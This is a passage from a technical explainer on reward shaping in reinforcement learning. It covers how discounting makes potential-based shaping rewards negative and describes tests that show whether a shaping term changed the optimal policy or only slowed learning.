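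Müller and Kudenko's analysis may explain why the discount caused trouble. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is negative unless the potential rises by at least (1 − γ)/γ of its current value. At γ = 0.99, a rise in potential from 0.900 to 0.905 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. The robot's controller acts 100 times a second, so many useful movements are probably too small to earn a positive shaping reward.

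### Telling the two failures apart

The first check is to compare the return on the task reward alone with the shaped return and with the results of an unshaped agent throughout training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the shaping reward has probably changed the optimum. If both stay low, the learner has more likely failed to find the optimal policy. Neither pattern is conclusive, because both reflect only the policies learned so far, and the agent may never have tried the best one.

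A known good policy, such as the straight route in the four-state task, makes the evidence much stronger because a designer can compare its shaped return with the agent's. Ng, in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls the general method the "Optimization Verification test". The MysteryPath calculation is one such test, and agents trained on a bonus supplied the better policy that the test requires.

Solving a small version of the task exactly, with and without F, shows definitively whether F changes the optimal policy in that version. A program applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, then lists the best actions in each state under R and under R + F. If F is derived from a potential Φ, a stricter check is that every shaped action value should equal the original minus Φ(s). This holds for any potential, so a designer can run the check with random values of Φ in the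 non-terminal states. Any other difference reveals a mistake, such as a missing discount or a non-zero terminal potential.

The small version must use the same discount factor as the real task and end episodes in the same way. A bonus of 0.1 for entering C leaves the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 0.9 but changes it at γ = 0.99. If the shaping reward F depends on earlier visits, the state must include them. Even when everything matches, the small version can't show whether an agent can find the optimum in the full-sized task.

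Removing F late in training is often the easiest way to test whether it changed the optimum. Suppose a bonus of 0.2 has taught an agent to walk between S and C. The agent correctly estimates the value of going to M at 0.9, but its estimate for going to C is 1.053. Once the bonus stops, a single lap lowers the estimate for C to 0.853, and the agent heads for the goal. But if it has never found the goal, its estimate for M may still be 0, and it will keep looping unless it explores. So an agent that fails to recover doesn't show that F left the optimum unchanged.

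Recovery after F is removed is also ambiguous. Removing the MysteryPath penalty might free the agents to explore, even though the penalty never made staying put optimal. Extra training alone may be enough for recovery, so a second copy of the agent should continue with F for the same number of steps. If only the copy without F recovers, F was holding the agent back, but the test can't distinguish whether F changed the optimal policy or only misled the learner.

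Removing a potential can also temporarily set the agent back. Its estimates are lower than the true values by Φ(s), and as it corrects them one at a time, it may rank actions wrongly. If the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora's result shows that adding Φ(s) to every estimate in state s when the shaping stops fixes this.
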